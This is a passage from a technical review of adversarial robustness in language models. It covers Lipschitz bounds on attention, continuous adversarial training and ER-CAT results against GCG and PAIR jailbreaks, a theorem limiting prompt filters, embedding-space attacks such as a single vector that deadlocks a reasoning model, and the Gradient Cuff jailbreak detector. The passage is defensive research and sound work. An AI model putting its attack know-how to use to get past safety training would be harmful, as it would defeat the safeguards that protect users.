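If a token splits its attention evenly between two others, $g=0.5\times1=0.5$, the maximum. If it spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, $g=0.01$. If it gives one token a weight of 0.99 and another 0.01, $g\approx0.02$. Attention is therefore most sensitive when it is split evenly between two tokens, and least sensitive when it is very concentrated or very diffuse. Because $g$ never exceeds 0.5, the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of ½. Luo and colleagues confirmed this value and corrected earlier work that had put the constant at 1.

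For a whole attention head (one of several copies of the operation that run in parallel in a layer), Yudin and colleagues obtained

$$\|J\|\le\|V\|\Big(\|P\|+2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\max_i \sigma(P_i)\Big).$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input, $X$ is the matrix of token vectors, $P$ is the matrix of attention weights, and $\sigma(P_i)$ is the softmax sensitivity for token $i$, which $g$ bounds. In theory this bound can grow in proportion to $n$, worse than $\sqrt n$. But it was tighter than the earlier bounds in every layer and head of a large image transformer that cuts each picture into 196 pieces.

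JaSMin (Jacobian Softmax norm Minimization) is a training penalty based on this analysis. For every head in every layer, it adds the logarithm of the largest $g$ across tokens to the loss. The penalty pushes attention away from the sensitive middle range. A variant divides $g$ by a similar quantity for the $k$-th largest weight, which favours attention spread over at least $k$ tokens.

Yudin and colleagues fine-tuned an image transformer with each version and attacked it at radii of 2/255 and 4/255. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-100 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

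| Dataset and training | Clean | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, no penalty | 91.05 | 27.47 | 13.11 | 2.10 |
| CIFAR-100, JaSMin | 88.83 | 32.58 | 18.90 | 3.62 |
| CIFAR-100, variant with $k=10$ | 91.08 | 30.29 | 15.47 | 2.45 |
| Imagenette, no penalty | 98.00 | 45.02 | 15.13 | 6.86 |
| Imagenette, variant with $k=30$ | 97.07 | 48.18 | 20.67 | 10.62 |

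The penalty considerably reduced the local sensitivity of the whole CIFAR-100 network but made it only slightly more robust. At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-100, JaSMin's accuracy was 32.58% against four-step PGD but only 3.62% against the stronger AutoAttack, so most of the apparent robustness under PGD was not real. The adversarially trained transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested on ImageNet had 67.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius. The datasets differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a moderate drop in local sensitivity does not replace adversarial training.

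The softmax sensitivity that bounds the response to the input also bounds the gradients for the weights inside $A$ during training. When attention is nearly uniform or fixed on one token, those weights get little signal to learn from. Training would then be difficult because the gradients are too small, not because the loss surface is rough.

All of JaSMin's tests used images. Its basic penalty could in principle apply to a chat model, but the variant would need modification. Under masked attention, the first $k-1$ tokens have fewer than $k$ tokens to attend to, which makes the variant's penalty infinite.

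### From perturbed embeddings to perturbed inputs

A Lipschitz bound limits how far an attack can move a model's output, but it doesn't explain why continuous adversarial training (CAT) should protect a model against changed tokens. CAT trains the model on perturbed embeddings, most of which match no text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives the first theoretical explanation of why this should work, using a transformer simple enough to solve analytically.

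Their model does linear regression from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains $N$ examples, and example $i$ consists of a vector $x_i$ of $d_0$ numbers and a label $y_i=w^{\top}x_i$. The prompt ends with an unlabelled vector $x_q$, and the model has to predict its label, $w^{\top}x_q$. The hidden weights $w$ change from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer them from the examples. For instance, if each vector is a single number and the examples label 1 as 3 and 2 as 6, the model should label 4 as 12.

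The model multiplies each vector by an embedding matrix $W$ to get $d$ numbers, then passes them through one attention layer without the softmax. During training, an attacker representing CAT adds a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$ to the embedding of every example. During testing, an attacker representing a jailbreak suffix changes the original vectors of the last $M$ examples by at most $\rho$ each, before the embedding step. Neither attacker can alter the labels or the final question.

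The worst-case training loss has no convenient formula. Fu and Wang therefore split the attacked prediction error into the ordinary error and three terms that contain the perturbation, and replaced the perturbation terms with upper limits. The resulting surrogate loss is never smaller than the real one. Given a standard choice of starting weights and training in infinitely small steps, its minimum gives the prediction

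$$\hat y=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,x_i^{\top}B\,x_q,\qquad B=W^{\top}\big(W\Gamma\Lambda W^{\top}+\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)\,\varepsilon^2 I\big)^{-1}W\Lambda.$$

$\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the input vectors, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of its diagonal entries, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\Gamma=\frac{N+1}{N}\Lambda+\frac1N\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)I$.

The radius $\varepsilon$ appears inside the inverse, so a larger radius makes $B$ smaller. When each vector is a single number, $\Lambda=W=1$ and there are many examples, the formula reduces to $B\approx1/(1+\varepsilon^2)$. $B$ is then about 1 at $\varepsilon=0$, a half at $\varepsilon=1$ and a fifth at $\varepsilon=2$. A change to any $x_i$ affects the prediction only through $B$, so at $\varepsilon=2$ a given attack on the inputs moves the prediction a fifth as far as it would at $\varepsilon=0$. In the toy model, training against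 perturbed embeddings protects against perturbed inputs by shrinking $B$.

The same shrinkage also makes predictions less accurate when there is no attack. At $\varepsilon=2$, a model that should predict 12 predicts about 2.4. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the prediction approaches zero regardless of the examples, much as in Liu and colleagues' linear classifiers.

Fu and Wang's main theorem bounds the test error $\mathcal R$, which is the average of half the squared error under the worst suffix attack:

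$$\mathcal R\le O\!\left(\Big(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1).$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix $W$, the factors by which it stretches vectors along $d$ perpendicular directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The notation $O(\cdot)$ omits constant factors. The factor in front grows with the number $M$ of attacked examples and the size $\rho$ of each change, and it falls as the number $N$ of examples rises. The theorem requires $d\le d_0$, so the embedding cannot have more dimensions than the input.

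Suppose $W$ has four singular values, all equal to 1. The fraction is then $4/(1+\varepsilon^4)$, which is 4 at $\varepsilon=0$, 2 at $\varepsilon=1$ and about 0.24 at $\varepsilon=2$. Fu and Wang conclude that a larger radius in the embedding space improves robustness in the input space, and that this explains why CAT works on real language models.

### How far the bound supports that conclusion

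The theorem gives an upper bound on the error, and a bound can fall while the error stays the same. The bound also contains a constant term that no choice of $\varepsilon$ removes. A model that always predicts zero also has a constant error, equal to half the average squared label, which no attack can increase. The bound is therefore compatible with a model that becomes robust because it no longer makes useful predictions.

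The singular values in the bound are those of the trained matrix, so they can change with $\varepsilon$. In the one-number case with many examples, suppose the embedding multiplies every input by $s$. The lowest possible surrogate loss for that $s$ is about $2\varepsilon^2/(s^2+\varepsilon^2)$. At $\varepsilon=2$ it is 1.6 for $s=1$ and 0.4 for $s=4$. Training can therefore reduce the loss by enlarging the embeddings until a perturbation of fixed size has little effect. If the four singular values in the example above grew from 1 to 4, the fraction at $\varepsilon=2$ would be 3.76, almost as high as with no adversarial training. A larger radius lowers the bound if the singular values stay the same, but the theorem does not guarantee that they do.

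The radius $\varepsilon$ must also be comparable to $\sigma_{\min}$, the smallest singular value of the embedding matrix, to have an effect. Fu and Wang train real models with $\varepsilon=0.05$. With four singular values of 1, that radius would lower the fraction from 4 to 3.99998. Whether it has a larger effect in a given chat model depends on that model's $\sigma_{\min}$.

Fu and Wang defend the comparison with real models by noting that a language model's embedding step is also a matrix multiplication. A token can be written as a list of zeros with a 1 in the token's position, and multiplying this list by the embedding matrix gives the token's vector. The requirement $d\le d_0$ then holds, since vocabularies usually have more entries than embeddings have dimensions. But in this representation every pair of distinct tokens is the same distance apart, $\sqrt2$. Replacing "the" with "a"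 is as large a change as replacing "rat" with "uncle", so distance cannot distinguish a small input perturbation from a large one when a single token is replaced.

The toy model also has only one layer and no softmax, and it predicts a number, whereas a chat model has to decide whether to refuse. The theory identifies a plausible mechanism by which training against embedding perturbations can reduce a model's response to its inputs in general, but it cannot predict how strong this effect is in a chat model.

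### ER-CAT, a training method based on the theory

The bound suggests that uneven singular values are harmful. Singular values of 2, 1, 1 and 0.5 give a fraction of 289 at $\varepsilon=0$ and 17 at $\varepsilon=1$, compared with 4 and 2 when all four equal 1. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the spread of the singular values to the CAT loss $\mathcal L_{\text{CAT}}$:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2,$$

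where $\bar\sigma$ is the average singular value and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They call the method ER-CAT, for embedding-regularized CAT. The penalty is zero whenever the singular values are equal, even if all are very large, so it does not prevent the model from enlarging its embeddings.

They trained six chat models with each method and attacked them with 100 harmful requests, using four suffix attacks and two attacks that rewrite the whole prompt. They tried each jailbreak prompt five times, and the attack success rate is the average over all attempts. To measure usefulness, they had a judge model compare the answers with those of Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins, corrected for the length of its answers. Each cell in the table gives the percentage for CAT and then for ER-CAT.

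| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6 → 16.4 | 7.8 → 16.0 | 36.66 → 65.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4 → 7.6 | 12.2 → 16.2 | 15.76 → 29.09 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6 → 15.6 | 13.4 → 4.6 | 67.51 → 65.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 → 2.4 | 5.0 → 3.8 | 45.71 → 29.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 → 16.8 | 15.2 → 13.6 | 77.07 → 74.06 |
| Gemma-2B | 18.0 → 16.0 | 4.4 → 3.6 | 41.75 → 40.37 |

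Fu and Wang read these results as a better tradeoff between robustness and usefulness. That fits Llama-2-7B, where GCG success fell by 8 points and PAIR success by almost 9, while win rate fell by less than 2. Vicuna-7B's win rate rose by 28 points, but PAIR succeeded twice as often. The result for Llama-3.1-8B was clearly worse, since its win rate fell by 16 points while GCG and PAIR success fell by only about 1 point each. BEAST, another suffix attack, succeeded against it 9.0% of the time under ER-CAT, up from 4.4%. No model improved on all three of GCG, PAIR and win rate. Two became more useful but easier to attack, and the other four became harder to attack but less useful.

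Besides adding the penalty, Fu and Wang also lowered the weight on the adversarial part of the loss, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests, from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT. The lower weight could by itself explain why Vicuna and Mistral became more useful and less robust. Training with the lower weight and no penalty would separate the two effects.

Varying the strength of the penalty gives little support to the theory. As $\beta$ went from 0.2 to 1.0, GCG success on Vicuna ranged from 12% to 30% and the win rate from 57% to 70%, with no steady trend in either. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG success stayed between 14% and 19%. Fu and Wang suggest that their optimizer, AdamW, cancels the effect of $\beta$ because it rescales gradients. But AdamW rescales the combined gradient, so a larger $\beta$ should still increase the penalty's influence unless one part of the loss already dominates.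 The experiment shows that ER-CAT can be a useful alternative to CAT for some models, but it does not show that more even singular values are the reason.

### Short training suffixes and long attacks

Fu and Wang's analysis grew out of *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025). That paper uses the same kind of regression task, but the attacker changes the input examples directly in both training and testing. The robustness bound depends on the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M_{\text{train}}$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of examples changed in each phase. To keep this ratio constant, the training suffix needs to grow only with the square root of the attack's length, so an attack four times as long requires a training suffix twice as long. In experiments on chat models, attack success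 rose with the same ratio.

This matters in practice because searching for long adversarial suffixes takes a lot of computation. The formula for $\hat y$ above suggests why short ones can be enough. A linear transformer applies the same matrix $B$ to every example in the prompt, so what it learns from attacks on a few positions also applies to the rest.

The suffix result is compatible with the finding that attention becomes more sensitive as prompts grow, because Castin and colleagues' bound holds for any weights and describes the worst possible input, while the suffix result describes weights already trained to resist an attack. The suffix result covers only longer attacks of the same type, and is no reason to expect protection against a prompt that PAIR has rewritten from beginning to end.

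### An impossibility theorem for prompt filters

Some defences rewrite each prompt before the model receives it, without changing the model. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on such defences in *The Defense Trilemma* and checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

Let $f(x)$ be a score for how harmful the model's response to prompt $x$ is, and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold $\tau$. A filter $D$ turns each prompt $x$ into another prompt $D(x)$. The theorem states that no filter can have all three of these properties:

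- It is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It makes every response safe, so that $f(D(x))<\tau$ for all $x$.

The theorem assumes that $f$ is continuous, that both safe prompts and prompts with scores above $\tau$ exist, and that the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece). The proof takes a sequence of safe prompts that converges to a prompt on the edge of the safe region. The filter leaves each safe prompt unchanged, so by continuity it also leaves the prompt at the edge unchanged. That prompt has a score of exactly $\tau$, which is not below the threshold.

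This failure can be mild, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let prompts be numbers from 0 to 1, with $f(x)=x$ and $\tau=0.5$. The filter $D(x)=\min(x,0.5)$ is continuous and leaves safe prompts unchanged. It fails the third condition because some rewritten prompts score exactly 0.5, though none scores higher. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is harmless if responses at the threshold are benign.

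They also proved a stronger result, that a whole region of prompts stays above the threshold if $f$ rises near the edge at a rate $G>\ell(K+1)$. Here $K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the filter, and $\ell$ is the largest change in score per unit of distance that the filter moves a prompt. In the example above, $G=K=\ell=1$, so the condition fails.

To test this result, Bhatt and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses on a grid of prompts that varied in how indirectly they asked for harmful content and how strongly they appealed to authority. They applied a smooth filter that met the theorem's condition. The theorem implied that three grid cells would stay unsafe, and all three did, along with 65 others. They made this filter weak by having it move prompts almost at right angles to the direction that lowered the score fastest. A second filter, which was not continuous and so fell outside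 the theorem, could move prompts up to eight grid cells and left no cells unsafe.

Real prompts are strings of separate tokens, so they do not form a connected space. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues proved that a filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every response safe must map two different prompts to the same prompt. This is hardly an obstacle, because any filter that replaces a harmful request with an existing harmless one maps both requests to the harmless one.

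As Bhatt and colleagues state, the theorem does not cover adversarial training, which changes the model, and therefore $f$, instead of the prompt. If training brought every score down to $\tau$ or below, the theorem's assumption that some prompts score above $\tau$ would fail. GPT-5 mini came close to this on the grid, with no score above 0.5. The theorem therefore does not show that adversarially trained models must remain vulnerable to jailbreaks.

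The analysis bears on whether smoothness is desirable in a chat model. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and a prompt scores $c$ above the threshold, every prompt within a distance of $c/L$ is unsafe too. A smoother model therefore has a wider unsafe region around each successful jailbreak. In the grid data that Bhatt and colleagues used, Llama-3-8B had a nearly flat surface and an average harmfulness score of 0.93, while GPT-OSS-20B had a much more rugged surface and a lower average of 0.73.

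## Measurements of input sensitivity in language models

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of an image classifier before and after adversarial training. The equivalent experiment on a chat model would compare its input gradients, curvature or local Lipschitz constants before and after adversarial training against jailbreaks. This would be the most direct test of the image findings, but no published study appears to have run it. Most of the available measurements come from models without adversarial training, or show how well attacks work instead of how steep the loss is.

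The closest evidence comes from ordinary safety fine-tuning, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests without using attacks during training. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) reports that, on prompts generated from an artificial grammar, this fine-tuning lowered a model's sensitivity, measured as a Lipschitz constant, for unsafe prompts and raised it for safe ones. The values for jailbreak prompts were closer to those for safe prompts, though the two groups did not fully overlap. This fits the idea that a jailbreak works by making the model process a harmful request like a harmless one.

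If adversarial training has a similar effect, it might make the model smoother on harmful requests and rougher on harmless ones while barely changing the average sensitivity over all prompts. A good test would therefore measure the two groups separately.

A study of language models would also need more than one measure of smoothness. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) reports that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shrank the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the input) by at most a factor of three. Adding a penalty on the Lipschitz constant of the loss brought the reduction to a factor of ten. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a ninetyfold drop in the gradient of the loss on ImageNet. These results come from different networks and datasets, but they also measure different quantities. The gradient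 of the loss shrinks even when a classifier merely becomes more confident.

### Distances between token embeddings

*MixAT* (2025) notes that a perturbed embedding generally matches no real token. Whether CAT ever trains a model on a real alternative to a prompt depends on how far each token's embedding is from its nearest neighbour.

Xhonneux and colleagues set CAT's radius at 0.05 to 0.1 times the average length of a model's token embeddings. The distances between tokens can be calculated from the cosine similarities reported in *LLaCO* (2026), which covers eight language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The average similarity between a token and its nearest neighbour, the other token with the most similar direction, ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 across the models.

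Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$ are a distance of

$$\|u-v\|=\sqrt{2-2c}$$

apart. That gives 1.24 for $c=0.23$ and 1.01 for $c=0.49$. The nearest other token is therefore typically 10 to 25 times as far away as CAT's radius allows. To fall inside even the larger ball, a neighbour of equal length would need a cosine similarity of at least 0.995. A difference in length cannot close the gap, because a vector with $c=0.49$ stays at least 0.87 away however long or short it is.

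A token's nearest neighbour is only about 11% to 28% closer to it than a random token is. The average similarity between two tokens was 0.016 to 0.030, which puts random pairs about 1.4 apart. Similarly, *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024) reports about 150 tokens equally far from a typical token in Mistral-7B, one of the models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained. Distance in embedding space is therefore only a weak guide to which word swaps are minor.

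There are exceptions. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that many vocabularies contain separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space, and that these pairs often lie close together. So do some punctuation marks and special tokens. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) reports that distances between vocabulary vectors in Llama go down to zero. A token with an unusually short vector could also have neighbours inside its ball, because CAT's radius depends on the average length. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that only a small fraction of token swaps have a negligible effect on the output.

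The calculation combines figures from different models. Xhonneux and colleagues trained none of the eight models in *LLaCO*, although Fu and Wang later applied CAT to Llama-3.1-8B. But the conclusion that CAT's ball around a typical token contains no other token would hold even if the models differed considerably, because the gap is so large.

### Rounding adversarial embeddings to real tokens

In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised a single embedding vector that, when placed before a mathematics problem, kept a model reasoning without reaching an answer. On 50 problems, a reasoning version of Llama reached the limit of 4,000 tokens every time with the vector, compared with 2% of the time without it. The attack failed when they replaced the vector with the nearest real token, and the attack loss returned to roughly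 its level before optimisation.

The attack still worked after small changes to the harmful vectors, so they were not isolated points. It also converged when Zhang and colleagues added random noise during optimisation with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 per entry, ten times that of the entries in the model's own embeddings. Rounding still made the attack fail at every noise level. Rounding every 300 steps during optimisation didn't help either, because the loss jumped each time and the jumps did not get smaller.

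Zhang and colleagues show that an attack on embeddings can succeed even when no nearby text attack does. Low robustness to embedding attacks may therefore exaggerate the danger from typed prompts. However, they placed no limit on the size of their vector, so it may have ended up very far from the vocabulary, and their result does not show that every attack inside a small ball would fail after rounding.

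Mathematical guarantees in embedding space cover regions too small to include typical token swaps. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses radii of 0.001 to 0.002 per coordinate for BERT-tiny, a very small language model. Even the closest two of the model's 30,522 tokens differ by 0.030 in some coordinate, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. In a toy classifier from *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026), the guaranteed radius is smaller than the average distance between a word and the same word with one letter missing.

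Chen and colleagues offer an approximate guarantee for a full-sized model, Qwen2.5-7B. They add random noise to the weights and treat a token swap as if it were a change to the embedding matrix. With noise of standard deviation 0.003, the model's average safety score was at least 0.9 out of 1. Their formula then keeps the score above one half if the swapped tokens move a total distance of less than

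$$0.003\times\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx0.0038,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Zhang and colleagues put the standard deviation of embedding entries at about 0.02, which for a vector of 4,096 numbers gives a length of about 1.3. If Qwen's embeddings are of similar size, the guarantee covers a change of about 0.3% of the length of one embedding.

Unlike a token swap, a perturbation within a ball can move every position in the prompt at once. For a 20-token prompt, CAT's limits allow a total movement of 0.22 to 0.45 embedding lengths, which is still less than the distance of about 1 between a token and its nearest neighbour. The total could reach 1 only if the prompt had 100 to 400 tokens, depending on the radius.

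Xhonneux and colleagues nevertheless found that CAT made models considerably more resistant to GCG, which adds a string of new tokens. The protection must therefore extend far beyond the region covered in training. Smoothness might extend further in language models than in image classifiers, whose robustness fades outside the training radius. Or CAT might teach the model something broader, such as refusing whenever the topic is harmful. We cannot tell from the distances alone which explanation is right.

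### How much output one embedding controls

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much of a model's output an attacker can dictate by changing its internal vectors. He took a string of random tokens, altered the vectors of the first few directly after the embedding layer, and tried to make the model continue with another random string. For each number of altered vectors $a$, he recorded the longest continuation $t_{\max}$ that the attack could force exactly in half of all attempts. The relation was close to linear,

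$$t_{\max}=\kappa a,$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens that one altered vector controls. It ranged from 24 to 128 in the eight models he tested, which had between 33 million and 2.8 billion parameters.

To compare models, Fort also calculated how many bits of input the attacker needs for each bit of output. This quantity, the attack resistance, is

$$\chi=\frac{dp}{\kappa\log_2V},$$

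where $d$ is the number of entries in a vector, $p$ is the number of bits per entry and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. In Pythia-70M, a vector has 512 entries of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. It controls 24.2 output tokens of about 15.6 bits each, or roughly 378 bits. The attack resistance is therefore about 22.

| Model | Entries per vector | Output tokens controlled by one vector | Attack resistance |
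|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |

Larger vectors generally gave the attacker more control, but the relation is loose. Phi-1's vectors are the same size as Pythia-1.4B's, but each controlled only a third as many output tokens. In Pythia-70M, placing up to 100 unrelated tokens between the altered vector and the output did not weaken the attack. Longer distances did, though one vector still controlled about eight output tokens with 2,000 tokens in between.

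Replacing tokens was a much weaker attack than changing vectors. In Pythia-70M, Fort needed about 12 replaced tokens to force one output token, 17 to force two and 33 to force four. He put the average at about eight replaced tokens per output token, so changing a vector gave roughly 200 times as much control as changing a token. Most of this difference arises because an attacker can choose much more information in a vector than in a token, which carries only about 15.6 bits. Eight replaced tokens per output token means an attack resistance of about 8, compared with 22 for vectors, so token attacks were more than twice as efficient per bit. Fort suggests this is because the model was trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors. His token search was greedy, fixing one position at a time, so a better search might need fewer tokens.

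Fort connects these results to image classifiers through what he calls a dimension mismatch. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values and ten possible labels. With so many directions and so few labels, the regions for different labels can all meet near a typical image, so a small change is enough to reach any of them. A language model has about 50,000 possible outputs for a single token and vastly more for a long answer. An attacker who controls only a few tokens has far fewer options than the model has outputs, so harmful regions need not lie near every prompt. On this account, the token vocabulary is a strong defence because it restricts what an attacker can enter.

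The linear relation supports the idea that control depends on how many input values the attacker can choose. Fort tested this further by letting the attack change only a fraction of each vector's entries, and by requiring one change to work on several prompts. Control fell about as much as the theory predicted.

But none of these experiments measured smoothness, because Fort did not limit the size of the changes. A function that multiplies its input by 0.001 is extremely smooth, yet an attacker who can choose any input can still produce any output. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) also sets no limit, because it searches for the worst output a model can produce. Without a limit, a smooth model and a rough one could have the same attack resistance. Fort names size-limited attacks as a next step and expects adversarial training to change attack resistance. Repeating his measurement with a size limit,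 before and after CAT, would be a practical way to run the missing experiment.

### Models that accept images

Chat models that accept pictures convert each one into a series of vectors, often called image tokens, and insert these among the text embeddings. Fort points out that an attacker who controls the picture can influence the model's internal vectors without going through the text vocabulary. Systems that insert retrieved documents as vectors have a similar vulnerability.

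Vision-language models would allow an unusually clean comparison, because the same network takes both continuous input (pixels) and discrete input (text). A researcher could measure the network's sensitivity to pixels with methods from image research, train it against jailbreaks in text embeddings, and then measure its sensitivity to pixels again. No one appears to have done this.

The closest evidence is on vector length, which *LatentLens* (2026) compares for image and text tokens in three language models, each combined with three image encoders. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, image tokens had much longer vectors than text tokens, with lengths sometimes above 100,000. In OLMo-7B, neither kind of token had vectors longer than about 1,000.

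Transformers normalise vectors before attention, so a change of size $\varepsilon$ to a vector of length $R$ moves the normalised vector by about $\varepsilon/R$. A perturbation radius that suits text embeddings could therefore be negligible for an image token whose vector is much longer. Robustness training on text embeddings may then cover hardly any of the changes that an image can produce, even if the absolute radius is the same for both.

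### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the smallest number of variables that can describe it. For example, it takes three coordinates to locate a point in a room, but only two to locate a point on a sheet of paper in that room, even if the sheet is curled. The data manifold is the surface on which the data lie, like the sheet. An adversarial example is on-manifold if it lies on this surface and off-manifold otherwise.

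*Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to explain why adversarial training affects some language models differently from image classifiers. The paper notes that on CIFAR-10, adversarial training improves robustness by about 40% and reduces clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary inputs) by 8%. In encoders such as BERT, which turn text into vectors for classification or search but do not generate text, it improves robustness by only about 10% on a news-topic task and raises clean accuracy by 1%. Earlier work had linked off-manifold examples to better robustness and on-manifold examples to better clean accuracy, so Altinisik and colleagues asked which kind adversarial training produces in each type of model.

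To estimate intrinsic dimension, they compared each data point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour with its distance to its nearest. If the intrinsic dimension is $I$, the ratio $\mu$ of these distances follows the distribution

$$f(\mu)=I\mu^{-(I+1)},\qquad \mu\ge1.$$

The median ratio is $2^{1/I}$, which is 1.41 for two dimensions and 1.035 for twenty. They then divided $I$ by the number of entries in the layer's vectors to compare layers of different sizes.

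A separate calculation measured how far adversarial examples leave the manifold. At each layer, Altinisik and colleagues found the $k$ directions in which the activations vary most. If $U$ is the matrix of those directions and $z$ is the normalised activation of an adversarial example, the part outside them is

$$e=z-UU^{\top}z.$$

An example counts as off-manifold if $e$ is longer than a chosen threshold. In a layer with a low intrinsic dimension, more directions lead off the manifold, so adversarial examples there should be off-manifold more often.

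Image classifiers and generative language models showed the same pattern. In three image classifiers and in Llama-2-7B, Vicuna and Mistral-7B, the first layer had the lowest relative intrinsic dimension and the largest share of off-manifold examples. The encoders BERT and RoBERTa showed the reverse, with lower intrinsic dimension and more off-manifold examples in later layers. Standard adversarial training perturbs the first layer, so it should produce mostly off-manifold examples in image classifiers and generative language models, and more on-manifold examples in encoders.

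An experiment on encoders supports this explanation. Altinisik and colleagues moved the perturbation to the last layer, where off-manifold examples were most common. BERT's robustness improved by 8.6% on news topics, 15.7% on film reviews and 28.8% on business reviews, while its clean accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinarily trained model. The gains for RoBERTa were 6.0%, 5.8% and 19.0%, respectively.

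The evidence is weaker for generative models. Their first layer already has the lowest intrinsic dimension, so the method reduces to standard adversarial training and doesn't test the effect of moving the perturbation to a better layer. The later version, *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025), cites other work in which perturbing several layers made generative models more robust. It isn't clear why several layers should be needed if the first is already the best one to perturb.

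The measure of off-manifold distance is also flawed because it treats the manifold as flat. The points on a curled sheet of paper vary in all three directions, so this method would count every nearby point as on-manifold, even those off the paper. Being off-manifold also differs from matching no token, since a perturbed embedding can stay within the directions in which real embeddings vary and still match no token in the vocabulary.

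If the explanation is right, a chat model should respond to adversarial training more like an image classifier than like BERT, becoming much more robust but losing some ordinary performance. Older experiments on BERT would then be a poor guide to chat models, even though both are transformers that process text.

### Gradients of refusal

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, measured an input gradient in chat models directly, though not in adversarially trained ones. They asked how sharply the chance of a refusal changes when the prompt's embeddings move. Their refusal loss is

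$$\phi(x)=1-p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the model refuses prompt $x$. A value near 1 means that the model almost always answers, and a value near 0 means that it almost always refuses.

They estimated $\phi$ by sampling several responses to the same prompt and counting those without a typical refusal phrase. This count has no exact gradient, so they added a small random vector to every token embedding in the prompt, sampled new responses and recorded how much the count changed. Repeating this with several random vectors gave an estimate of the gradient.

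In Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, harmful prompts tended to have a lower refusal loss and a larger gradient than harmless ones. Gradient Cuff uses both differences to detect jailbreaks. It rejects a prompt if the model refuses it more than half the time or if the gradient exceeds a threshold. The developer uses harmless prompts to set this threshold, for instance so that the system refuses no more than 5% of them. On Vicuna, Gradient Cuff reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 76.7% to 25.7%.

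Similarly, in the robust image classifier that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues examined, gradients were about seven times larger on images where an attack succeeded. In both cases, a large gradient indicates that the model's behaviour on that input is fragile.

Much of the difference in gradients could come from the refusal probability itself. Suppose the model computes an internal score $z$ and turns it into $\phi$ with the usual S-shaped logistic function. The gradient is then

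$$\nabla\phi=\phi(1-\phi)\,\nabla z.$$

The factor $\phi(1-\phi)$ is about 0.01 for a harmless prompt that the model answers 99% of the time, and 0.24 for a jailbreak that works 60% of the time. The gradient of $\phi$ is therefore about 24 times larger for the jailbreak, even if the internal score is equally sensitive in both cases.

Random sampling adds to the effect. The standard error of an estimate from $N$ responses is $\sqrt{\phi(1-\phi)/N}$, which is about five times larger when $\phi$ is 0.6 than when it is 0.99. The estimated gradient would therefore be larger for the jailbreak even if the true gradient were zero for both prompts. Any consistent difference is useful to Gradient Cuff for detection, but the measurements don't establish that the model is intrinsically rougher around harmful prompts.

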